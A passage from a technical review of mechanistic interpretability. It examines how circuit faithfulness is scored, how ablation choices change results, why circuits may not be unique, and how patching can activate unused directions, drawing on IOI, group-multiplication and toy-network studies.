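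Faithfulness alone does not establish that a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues built a "naïve" circuit without the backup or negative name movers. Its gap from the full model was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the circuit they recommend. Tests on random subsets quickly showed that the naïve circuit was incomplete, though the search for bad cases found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

"Interpretability in the Wild" acknowledges gaps in its explanation, including the role of the MLPs and what determines where the S-inhibition heads attend. It also tests the prediction that, if the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well as "John" should cause errors. With added sentences such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4%. This is good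 evidence that repetition matters to the full model, but it doesn't show that the circuit's 26 heads are responsible, and the paper concedes that someone could have found such examples without knowing the circuit.

### A normalised score

Later work usually divides by the range that the circuit could have recovered. If $m$ is the metric and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated, the score is

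$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the fully ablated model, and 1 means that it matches the full model. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit 2.7 and the fully ablated model 0.3. The score is 2.4 / 2.7, or 0.89, which passes the 85% target that Hanna and colleagues set. The same circuit could fare differently under other ablations, as in these invented figures:

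| What replaces the rest of the model | Full model | Circuit | All ablated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output of each outside head | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.89 |
| Output of each outside head on one other prompt | 3.0 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 0.66 |
| Mean value on each outside edge | 3.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 | 1.11 |

The circuit passes in the first row, fails in the second and overshoots in the third. A score above 1 means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does, so it isn't a better pass than a score of 1. The ablation may have removed something that was weakening the model's bias towards "Mary".

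Researchers can also ablate the circuit and leave the rest of the model running. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) calls the resulting score completeness, and a perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness. If ablating the circuit in the example leaves a logit difference of 1.2, completeness is 0.9 / 2.7, or 0.33, so a third of the behaviour remains without the circuit. This test takes less computation than the one Wang and colleagues proposed, because it checks only the case where $K$ is the whole circuit.

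### How much the ablation matters

The changes in the table resemble what happened when Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the IOI circuit. They first compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Then they varied the original IOI test one choice at a time:

- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised the score. With the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, even though this version best matches the original hypothesis.
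- Replacing activations with values from another prompt, instead of a mean, lowered it.
- Ablating at every token position, instead of only the specified ones, lowered it.
- Computing the mean over more three-name sentences raised it.

Even the order of averaging changed the score. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4.0 and 0.5 and the circuit's are 3.0 and 1.0, averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 89%. Taking a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and Miller and colleagues got much higher figures by taking the percentages first. They also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with a few outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average while differing from it on many individual prompts.

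Different ablations can give different results partly because of measurement noise, but also because they test different things. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that was compiled from a known program rather than trained. The program calculates the proportion of tokens so far that are the letter "x", and one of the model's attention heads needs each token's position. The positions are the same for every input, so swapping in an activation from another input preserves that information, and the edge carrying it looks unnecessary. Setting the edge to zero removes the information, so the edge looks essential.

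An earlier comparison of three automatic circuit-finding methods defined the correct circuit as the edges needed under zero ablation, though the methods relied on swapping activations. The methods seemed to miss part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues also used swaps to define the correct circuit, all three methods recovered it perfectly. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts has no best circuit until someone specifies the ablation. For IOI, zero ablation suits a researcher who wants to include how the model decides that a name comes next, and mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how it picks the name.

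### Formal tests of six circuits

A score of 87% is also hard to interpret without a comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues proposed statistical tests in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) and applied them to six published circuits. Three of the tests check for properties of an ideal circuit. In the equivalence test, the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often. In the independence test, the performance of the model without the circuit should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model. In the minimality test, removing any edge from the circuit should affect performance more than removing a randomly added, irrelevant edge.

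| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled into small models | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (predicting a variable name in code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a span of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The tests are strict. A circuit that scored 2.99 on every prompt where the model scored 3.00 would fail the equivalence test, because it would never score higher than the model. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss one.

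The IOI and greater-than circuits did better in comparisons with random circuits. Both were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But both were larger than necessary, since Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the IOI circuit and about 50% from the greater-than circuit with little effect on faithfulness. They conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random, which seems fair.

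### Finding and comparing circuits automatically

Both of these 2024 studies mostly examined circuits that people had found by hand. Researchers now often use algorithms that score every edge and keep the best ones. Patching each edge separately takes a run per edge, so edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

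$$(z'_u - z_u)^\top \nabla_v L$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the outputs of $u$ on the original and contrasting prompts, and $\nabla_v L$ is how steeply the loss changes with the input to $v$. The estimate goes wrong when the loss is flat near the original value but steep further away, because the edge then looks unimportant. Hanna and colleagues introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. They used five.

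The difference was large for subject–verb agreement, where plain EAP's circuits were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 edges. EAP had done well in earlier studies, which judged it by how many components its circuits shared with circuits found by hand. Hanna and colleagues show that shared components aren't enough, because a single missing edge can matter more than dozens of shared ones. Their circuit for naming a word's category ("diamonds" are "gems") and their circuit for matching capitals to countries shared 58% of their combined components. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit scored only 0.2 on categories.

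The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark made such comparisons more regular. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed the contrasting prompt for every example, so that researchers would no longer be testing slightly different tasks. They also noticed that people used "faithfulness" for two goals. Some wanted the parts that help performance, and others wanted every part that affects it, including parts that hurt. The benchmark has a measure for each:

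$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

Here $C_k$ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a proportion $k$ of the edges. In practice, the benchmark uses ten sizes from 0.1% to 100%. A higher CPR (circuit performance ratio) is better, while the ideal CMD (circuit–model distance) is 0. Leaving out the negative name movers could push the score above 1, which would raise CPR but count as an error under CMD.

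EAP-IG did best overall. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its CMD (lower is better) was 0.03, against 0.75 for random circuits. Exact patching of every edge scored 0.02 on the same test but 0.49 on Qwen-2.5. On a model trained to contain a known IOI circuit, exact patching scored 0.28 at picking out the known edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Mueller and colleagues ran it on fewer examples, which may be part of the reason. They also note that it scores each edge separately, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many edges at once.

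The benchmark ranks methods, so a good rank does not validate any particular circuit a method finds. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that the most successful approaches in the community competition that followed were combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable effects.

Papers from 2026 increasingly report results both for keeping only the circuit and for removing it. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) adds a removal score that shows how much the intact model depends on the circuit, a measure of damage to other tasks, and a summary score that gives more weight to small circuits. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) reports the keep-only and removal scores side by side and leaves values above 100% unchanged. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random edge sets of the same size, and every circuit outperforms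 all 100.

Measuring the damage from removing a set of heads can change the conclusion drawn from its faithfulness score. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compares its circuit with a set of heads it calls "Near-zero". In one model, under zero ablation, keeping only the Near-zero heads gave the highest faithfulness for several languages. But removing those heads did much less damage than removing the circuit. The paper suggests that the high score reflects redundancy, or that the ablation had switched off heads that were interfering with the behaviour.

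### When ablated components cancel

Ablating everything outside a circuit at once can hide components that matter. Suppose three components add to the score for the right answer:

$$A = 3, \qquad B = +2, \qquad C = -2$$

Suppose components $A$, $B$ and $C$ contribute 3, 2 and −2 to a model's output, for a total of 3. Ablating both $B$ and $C$ leaves the total at 3, so the circuit containing only $A$ has a perfect score. But removing $B$ alone lowers the total to 1, and removing $C$ alone raises it to 5. Both affect the output, and they may not cancel on another prompt. If $C$ contributes −1 there and the other contributions stay the same, the model's total is 4 while the circuit still gives 3.

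The completeness test would not help in this case either. It removes only components inside the circuit, so $B$ and $C$ always stay in the model together and cancel. Removing $A$ leaves 0 in both the circuit and the model, so the two agree.

Pruning algorithms make this more likely because they search many combinations and keep whichever gives a small circuit with a good score. A dispute over unusually readable circuits has made the problem more concrete.

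### The weight-sparse circuits

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code with most of their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks, they pruned the model to the smallest circuit that reached a target loss, replacing the activation of each removed part with its mean. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models of similar ability. For example, a circuit that chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

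They also ablated the circuits, and performance collapsed. On this evidence they describe the circuits as necessary and sufficient, and say that they "faithfully implement" the model's computations. Their best support is a prediction based on a circuit for counting nested brackets. The circuit averages a signal over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal and make the model choose the wrong closing bracket, and the full, unpruned model did make that mistake.

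A forum post from the Anthropic Fellows Program, *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, challenges the pruning method. Its author trained two-layer models on simple stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, and that these look readable. Four further experiments went less well for the method:

- The author invented a nonsense task in which the model should continue "when rita went to the woods," with "when", but use "is" if the name is male. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version, with "she" and "he", took about 10.
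- In the full model, a head attended strongly to the name. In the pruned circuit, the same head spread its attention evenly over the text, and this worked only because the remaining nodes hardly responded to anything except names.
- One node distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model. In the full model, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.
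- On prompts like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the model should answer "him", to match the first name. The author pruned using only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite gender to the second name. On same-gender pairs the full model was right 81% of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong.

The nonsense task shows that low task loss doesn't guarantee even behavioural faithfulness. Pruning favoured correct answers, whether or not the full model would have given them. The changes in attention and in the nodes' roles are more serious for claims about mechanism, because they can occur even when the circuit's outputs match the model's.

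These experiments don't show that the circuits Gao and colleagues published are wrong. The author used different models and tasks, and used zero ablation where Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Zero ablation gave smaller circuits, which surprised one person who replied, because they had generally found the opposite. The author later thought mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits. The author also says the results are evidence against the pruning algorithm, but little evidence about whether training sparse models is a good idea.

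Another possible cause is layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream. Pruning shrinks the activations and the final rescaling amplifies whatever is left, so a few nodes with a weak signal can produce a confident answer. When the author froze the scaling at its original values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. Freezing it improved results on same-gender pairs in the larger model but made them worse in the smaller one, so it isn't a complete fix.

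Pruning can find working circuits in random networks, which the post cited as a reason for concern, but one reply questioned how much this matters. Someone who searches enough random pieces of metal will eventually find a usable screw, but that doesn't mean a real screw's shape is no evidence of its purpose.

The most useful reply came from someone who had seen similar results with another method and attributed them to cancellation. They proposed ablating random subsets of the components outside the circuit instead of all of them. In the example above, with $A$ always on and the others on or off at random, the four possible totals are 3, 5, 1 and 3. Their average is still 3, so the test has to measure the error on each run, which would reveal the effects of $B$ and $C$ half the time. In a stricter version, an adversary chooses the subset that causes the largest error. Without limits, it could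 make even a faithful circuit fail by exploiting noise, so they suggested making it use the same subset for a whole batch of prompts.

Passing such a test would be much stronger evidence that a circuit is sufficient, but only for the ablations and prompts that the researchers tried.

### The sentence a high score permits

The IOI circuit has 26 attention heads at specified positions. On sentences from these 15 templates, those heads and all the MLPs together preserve 87% of GPT-2 small's average logit difference between the two names when the other head outputs are replaced by their means over three-name sentences. This score doesn't by itself support the broader claim that "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects using these 26 heads".

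## Saying "a circuit" or "the circuit"

Suppose two attention heads feed the same MLP, and the MLP gives its full response if at least one of them is active. This arrangement is an OR gate, so ablating either head alone has no effect. A circuit that includes only one of the heads therefore passes a faithfulness test, whichever head it is. A paper that calls one of these circuits "the circuit" based on that test hasn't ruled out the other.

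### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, built this OR gate into a toy one-layer transformer and compared it with two other gates. An AND gate responds only when both heads are active. In an ADDER gate, each head adds its own amount. The outputs are:

| Gate | Both heads active | Only head 1 | Only head 2 | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
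| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

They ran three circuit-finding methods on the OR gate. The first, ACDC, tests edges one at a time and permanently removes any that make little difference. If it tests head 1 first, the output doesn't change, so it discards that head. Removing head 2 as well would break the output, so ACDC keeps it. In the opposite order, ACDC keeps head 1. EdgePruning, which learns how much of each edge to keep, also found one head, and which one depended on its random starting values. EAP, the gradient method described earlier, found neither, because it estimates each edge's effect while all the others are intact.

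These experiments used noising, which corrupts parts of a clean run. With denoising, all three methods found both heads of the OR gate but had trouble with the AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore combine the two. They assign an edge to an AND gate if only noising finds it, to an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and to an ADDER gate if both do. This sorting is reliable only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size.

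The smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER edge but only one edge from each OR gate. A network with ten separate two-way OR gates would have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 such circuits, so picking the smallest circuit would not single one out.

Chen and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds. For 1,000-edge IOI circuits from EdgePruning, two circuits found by noising alone differed, on average, on about 90 more edges than two found by the combined method. The gap was 22 edges for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Circuits from the combined method were about as faithful as the ordinary ones, and Chen and colleagues concede that the benefit is so far mostly theoretical.

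The OR gates in the IOI circuit almost always joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. Two searches that return different induction heads may therefore describe the same steps. A researcher can resolve this kind of ambiguity by including every branch and reporting that any one is enough. Other ambiguities are harder to resolve because the competing explanations describe different steps.

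### Counting every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the field's usual tests single out one explanation. They required an explanation to give both an algorithm and where in the network it runs, and they trained networks small enough to check every candidate.

Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR. The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs A and B is 1. There are several ways to work this out:

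| A | B | At least one | Not both | Only A | Only B | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

One algorithm computes "at least one" and "not both" and outputs 1 if both are true. Another computes "only A" and "only B" and outputs 1 if either is true.

Researchers can look for the circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible sub-network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate. Each label had to fit the neuron's activations and the labels of the neurons feeding it. They found an average of about 536 labellings per circuit, or 45,543 in total.

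Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. To test whether certain neurons hold the value "only A", they patch in those neurons' activations from a run on another input. The network's output should change as the algorithm's would if its "only A" value were replaced with the one from that other input. Méloux and colleagues tested the two algorithms above and found 159 placements that passed for every pair of inputs. Both algorithms had such placements in the same network.

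A second XOR network shows how one circuit can have so many labels. One of its neurons has a high activation when both inputs are 0, a middle one when only one input is 1, and a low one when both are 1. Two readings of this neuron fit every observation. It computes "not both" if a researcher sets the threshold between "off" and "on" below the middle value, and "neither" if the threshold is above it.

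The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. A description that allowed three values would cover both readings of that neuron. Some of the 85 circuits may also be smaller working circuits with useless parts attached, since the search didn't require minimal circuits. And two of the algorithms that fit the second network amount to "at least one, and not both" and "neither none nor both". They use the same neurons with the labels reversed, so it is hard to see them as different mechanisms. But the two algorithms in the table compute different intermediate values, and both passed the causal test.

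As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first search. Among the networks with at least one valid explanation, none had exactly one under the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% did under the algorithm-first search. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the reduction levelled off after four gates.

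These networks are tiny and have only four possible pairs of clean inputs, so their behaviour puts few constraints on an explanation. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They accept that the problem might be milder in language models, but think that anyone who expects this should show why. *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, a 2026 paper by another group, argues that one task in a large language model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap.

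Méloux and colleagues know of no circuit paper that explicitly assumes a unique circuit. But they find phrases such as "discover the circuit" and "the circuit responsible" in well-known papers, including those on the IOI and subject–verb agreement circuits. In these phrases, "the" may only mean the circuit the researchers found.

### When two circuits count as the same

Researchers usually find a circuit from a sample of prompts, so the result is an estimate, and another sample might give a different circuit. In a later paper, *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat circuit discovery this way and analyse how much the results vary. To measure this variation, a researcher has to decide when two circuits are the same.

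*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how much depends on that decision. Its nine tasks use Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The model sees some hypotheses and a goal, and predicts the next command. Given proofs of $p$ and $q$ and the goal "$p$ and $q$", it should join the two proofs. A harder task asks for "($p$ and $q$) or $r$" without a proof of $r$, so the model also has to choose the left-hand side. All the tasks use random names and include irrelevant hypotheses. Because the rules of proof stay fixed, differences between circuits can't come from a change in the task.

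Sheng and Fu trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads at five levels of weight sparsity. They varied how they extracted and reported the circuits:

- They reported a compact circuit that preserves the model's predictions, a broader graph that adds the parts that read and route information, or the smallest tested circuit within a fixed limit on loss.
- In the two larger graphs, they treated the part of a head that looks for information (the query) and the part it matches against (the key) as one node or as two.
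- They changed the limit on loss.

They also compared circuits by their attention heads and by groups of connections of the same type. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of shared items divided by the number of distinct items across both lists. For example, two lists of ten heads with eight in common score 8/12, or 0.67.

The main comparison is between an ordinary model and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero. On prompts that both models got right, the overlap between their top ten heads was 0.666, but most of this apparent evidence of a shared circuit came from how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal scores, and the program took tied heads in numerical order. If both models have dozens of heads tied for the last few places, this rule fills both lists with the same low-numbered heads. When Sheng and Fu broke ties at random, without changing the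 models, circuits or scores, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about one shared head in every two comparisons.

The overlap between groups of connections was 0.163, compared with 0.155 for a random baseline, so it doesn't show a shared circuit either. A high overlap can also be close to chance. When Sheng and Fu repeatedly extracted circuits from the same model, the overlap was 0.78–0.80, but for the sparse model, random lists of the same size overlapped by 0.75–0.77.

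Some findings stayed the same despite the changes. Sheng and Fu compared models that had started reinforcement learning from different points and ranked them by the size of their circuits. The ranking did not change when they extracted the compact circuit again, or when they merged or separated queries and keys in the other two graphs. They warn that a stable ranking by size doesn't mean the method found the same components each time.

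As the study shows, a claim that two models share a circuit can depend on a tie-breaking rule that many papers would never mention. The low overlap between the ordinary and sparse models doesn't show that either has several circuits, because two models can work differently.

### Two explanations of group multiplication

Two teams can disagree about how to explain the same model, as happened with small networks that learned to combine permutations. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and predicts that single one. The 120 shuffles, with the rule for combining them, form the group $S_5$.

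*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that the networks use representations from group theory. A representation assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. On this account, the network converts both shuffles to matrices, multiplies them and picks the shuffle whose matrix matches the result. The account fitted some groups better than others, explaining 95–98% of the variance in the outputs of networks trained on addition modulo 113 but only 59% for one of the $S_5$ networks.

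In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the setup exactly and came to a different conclusion. They noticed that neurons took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset, which is a set of shuffles such as all those that move the card in place 1 to place 3.

One neuron in their account helps to check whether the card in place 1 ends up in place 5. Say the first shuffle moves this card to place $j$, and the second shuffle moves the card in place $k$ to place 5. The neuron receives one number for each shuffle:

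| Place ($j$ or $k$) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input from the first shuffle, by $j$ | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Input from the second shuffle, by $k$ | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The sum is $2(k-j)$. If it is positive, the neuron fires. If it is negative, a partner neuron with the signs reversed fires instead. Neither fires when the sum is zero, which happens only when $j = k$, and then the card ends up in place 5. The 25 combinations of starting and final place together determine the whole shuffle.

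Stander and colleagues tested their circuit with causal experiments and described the networks as completely reverse-engineered. They also wrote that it is very hard to be confident about one's conclusions, even in such a simple setting.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found structure that both earlier papers missed. For $S_5$, the main example is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. The matrix of any shuffle rearranges these vectors, much as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Each neuron's input from a shuffle depends only on where the matrix sends one of these vectors, so it takes at most five values.

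This explains why Chughtai and colleagues found representation matrices in the weights. It also explains why Stander and colleagues found that the neurons are constant on cosets, since the shuffles that move a given vector to the same place form a coset.

Wu and colleagues also wrote down how the neurons combine. Let $x$ and $y$ be the two input shuffles, $z$ a candidate answer, $\rho$ the assignment of matrices and $\mathcal{B}$ the set of vectors. One circuit gives $z$ the score

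$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b, b' \in \mathcal{B}} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \; \text{ReLU}[a^\top(b - b')]$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When $z$ is the right answer, $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$ is the shuffle that changes nothing, so its matrix leaves $b'$ where it is. The product of $b$ and $b'$ is then largest when they are the same vector, but in that case the ReLU term is zero and there is no penalty. With a wrong answer, the matrix can line up two different vectors and incur a large penalty. A trained network adds up several circuits of this kind.

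To compare this explanation with the earlier ones, Wu and colleagues turned explanations into proofs about accuracy. Their program uses an explanation to build an idealised version of the network. It then calculates the right answer's lead over the others in that version, and how far the real network's outputs can differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than the possible difference, the real network must also be right. The program has to return a valid lower limit on accuracy even if the explanation is wrong, but a bad explanation gives a useless limit, such as zero.

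Trying all 14,400 pairs of shuffles would give the exact accuracy without any explanation, so a good explanation should save time. With the new explanation, Wu and colleagues could guarantee a minimum accuracy three times faster than by trying every pair, and for 45% of the $S_5$ networks that minimum was at least 95%. With only the earlier explanations, they could not get a useful guarantee faster than by trying every pair.

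*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes the outcome as two partly correct papers that a third reconciled. That seems right for the networks with strong guarantees. For the other 55%, either the explanation is incomplete or the proof method is too loose to show that it is correct. The proofs show that the new explanation captures more of the computation than the earlier ones, but they don't rule out another explanation with an equally good guarantee.

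### Does there have to be one answer?

Méloux and colleagues set out several positions on whether uniqueness matters. On a pragmatic view, an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the model. Their example is a dispute over a method that searches a network's activations for an algorithm's variables. Critics argued that the method's interventions could activate dormant pathways and so misrepresent the mechanism. Its defenders replied that its explanations still let people predict and manipulate the model. This reply is a good defence of the method's usefulness, but it doesn't settle whether the explanations describe what the model normally does.

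An incomplete circuit may not be enough even for someone who only wants to control the model's behaviour. In the OR gate, activating either head switches the behaviour on, so a circuit with one head is enough for that. But switching it off requires disabling both heads, so a developer who disabled only the head named in a paper would see no change.

Someone trying to understand the model might want a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that choosing the simplest one will provide it, since rejecting a completely different explanation for having one more node seems arbitrary. They find stricter criteria more promising. These would require an explanation to account for every part of the network's state, or experiments to justify leaving a part out.

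They also discuss a proposal, borrowed from neuroscience, to trust an explanation more when it passes several different kinds of test. The group-multiplication dispute is a good argument for this. Causal experiments supported Stander and colleagues' circuit, but only a different kind of test showed how much the circuit left out.

A neural network's behavior may not always have a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities but make identical predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of neural networks could likewise differ but make the same predictions.

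Researchers can test competing explanations against each other if the explanations imply different results for some possible experiment. Each of the two one-head circuits for an OR gate wrongly implies that ablating its own head would break the behaviour, so researchers can test and reject both. If two explanations imply the same results for every input and every possible intervention, the choice between them is a matter of convenience.

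### What would justify "the circuit"

An author can justify "the circuit" by showing that no other circuit passes the same tests. That requires defining the candidate circuits, because uniqueness depends on the units, the type of ablation, the prompts and the required score. In a very small network, researchers can check every candidate. When Méloux and colleagues did this, they usually found that many circuits passed.

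Nobody can check every candidate circuit in a language model, so the author has to look for alternatives. Rerunning the search with different seeds, orders and samples of prompts helps, but a biased method can return the same circuit every time. Searching for a faithful circuit that overlaps as little as possible with the first is more convincing, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found its alternatives this way. The author should also use denoising to find backup branches, and check that removing the whole circuit removes the behaviour. When reporting the overlap between circuits, the author should compare it with a random baseline and state the rule for ties.

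If this search finds rival circuits that differ only in which interchangeable heads they include, the author can still make a definite claim about the steps, such as "the model detects the repeated name and suppresses it", as long as separate experiments support them. The claim about particular heads should remain indefinite. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues followed circuits through training and across model sizes and found, similarly, that the algorithm and the types of component often persisted while the individual heads changed.

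By this standard, the 26 heads that Wang and colleagues reported for IOI are "a circuit", because their naïve circuit, with fewer heads, matched the model's average score more closely. An author could write "the circuit" for the two heads together in the toy OR gate, because the four combinations in the table cover every case and show that no other part is involved.

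## Saying what a component represents or computes

A researcher who writes that GPT-2 small "detects the repeated name and suppresses it" makes a claim about what the model's parts do. Such a claim is harder to support than the claim that a part matters. A radio goes silent when its fuse is removed and plays again when the fuse is put back, but the fuse doesn't determine which station plays. Similarly, an attention head can matter to a behaviour without playing the role its label suggests.

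### Why the usual evidence falls short of a role

A successful probe reaches only the lowest rung of the verb ladder, so it leaves open whether the model uses the information.

Ablation can show that a model needs a head, but not what the head does. In *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, Quirke (2026) describes a head in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that could easily have been named an "arithmetic head", because ablating it hurt arithmetic more than other tasks. In a larger test, ablation hurt comparison questions about as much as arithmetic. The model lost 11 of 120 arithmetic answers (9%) and 10% on comparison questions, mostly about clock times. Restoring the head's output repaired all the damage when done while the model was producing its answer, but almost none when done while it was reading the question. Quirke concludes that the head helps to support the answer and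 doesn't select the operation.

Steering can succeed with a direction that the model never produces by itself.

A role label implies a more specific prediction. Suppose a head's output represents which name in a sentence is repeated. If a researcher replaces the head's output on a sentence that repeats the first name with its output on one that repeats the second, the model should behave as if only that fact had changed. This is a much better test of a role, but it can also mislead.

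### Patching a direction the model does not use

An activation can carry several kinds of information at once, so researchers often swap only the part that lies along one direction. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, $h$ the activation in the current run and $h'$ the activation from another run, the patch is

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h + (v^\top h' - v^\top h)\,v$$

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that this can work along a direction that plays no part in the model's normal computation. Their simplest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input $x$ to its output $y$:

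$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

Unit 1 tracks the input but has no effect on the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is dormant, since it is 0 for every input. Unit 3 does all the work. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in values from a run on 5:

| What the researcher patches | Hidden values | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
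| Unit 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| The sum of the unit 1 and unit 2 directions | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Units 1 and 2 in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The sum direction is $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The two runs differ along it only because unit 1 differs, but the patch spreads that difference over units 1 and 2, raising each by 2. The change in unit 1 doesn't affect the output, but unit 2 becomes active for the first time and adds 4. This makes the output 5, as it would be if this direction carried the input.

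Transformers can have many such directions. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 hidden activations, which a matrix maps to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activations therefore have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries name position in the IOI task, meaning whether the repeated name comes first or second. They trained one direction in the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8, each to change the model's answer as much as possible when patched. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. The table gives the average percentage by which each patch reduced the model's logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

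| What they patched | Layer 8 MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part is what the matrix discards in the case of the MLP, and what doesn't affect where the name movers attend in the case of the residual stream. Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part, and patching the whole MLP made the model slightly more confident in the right name. The three-unit network showed the same pattern. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers.

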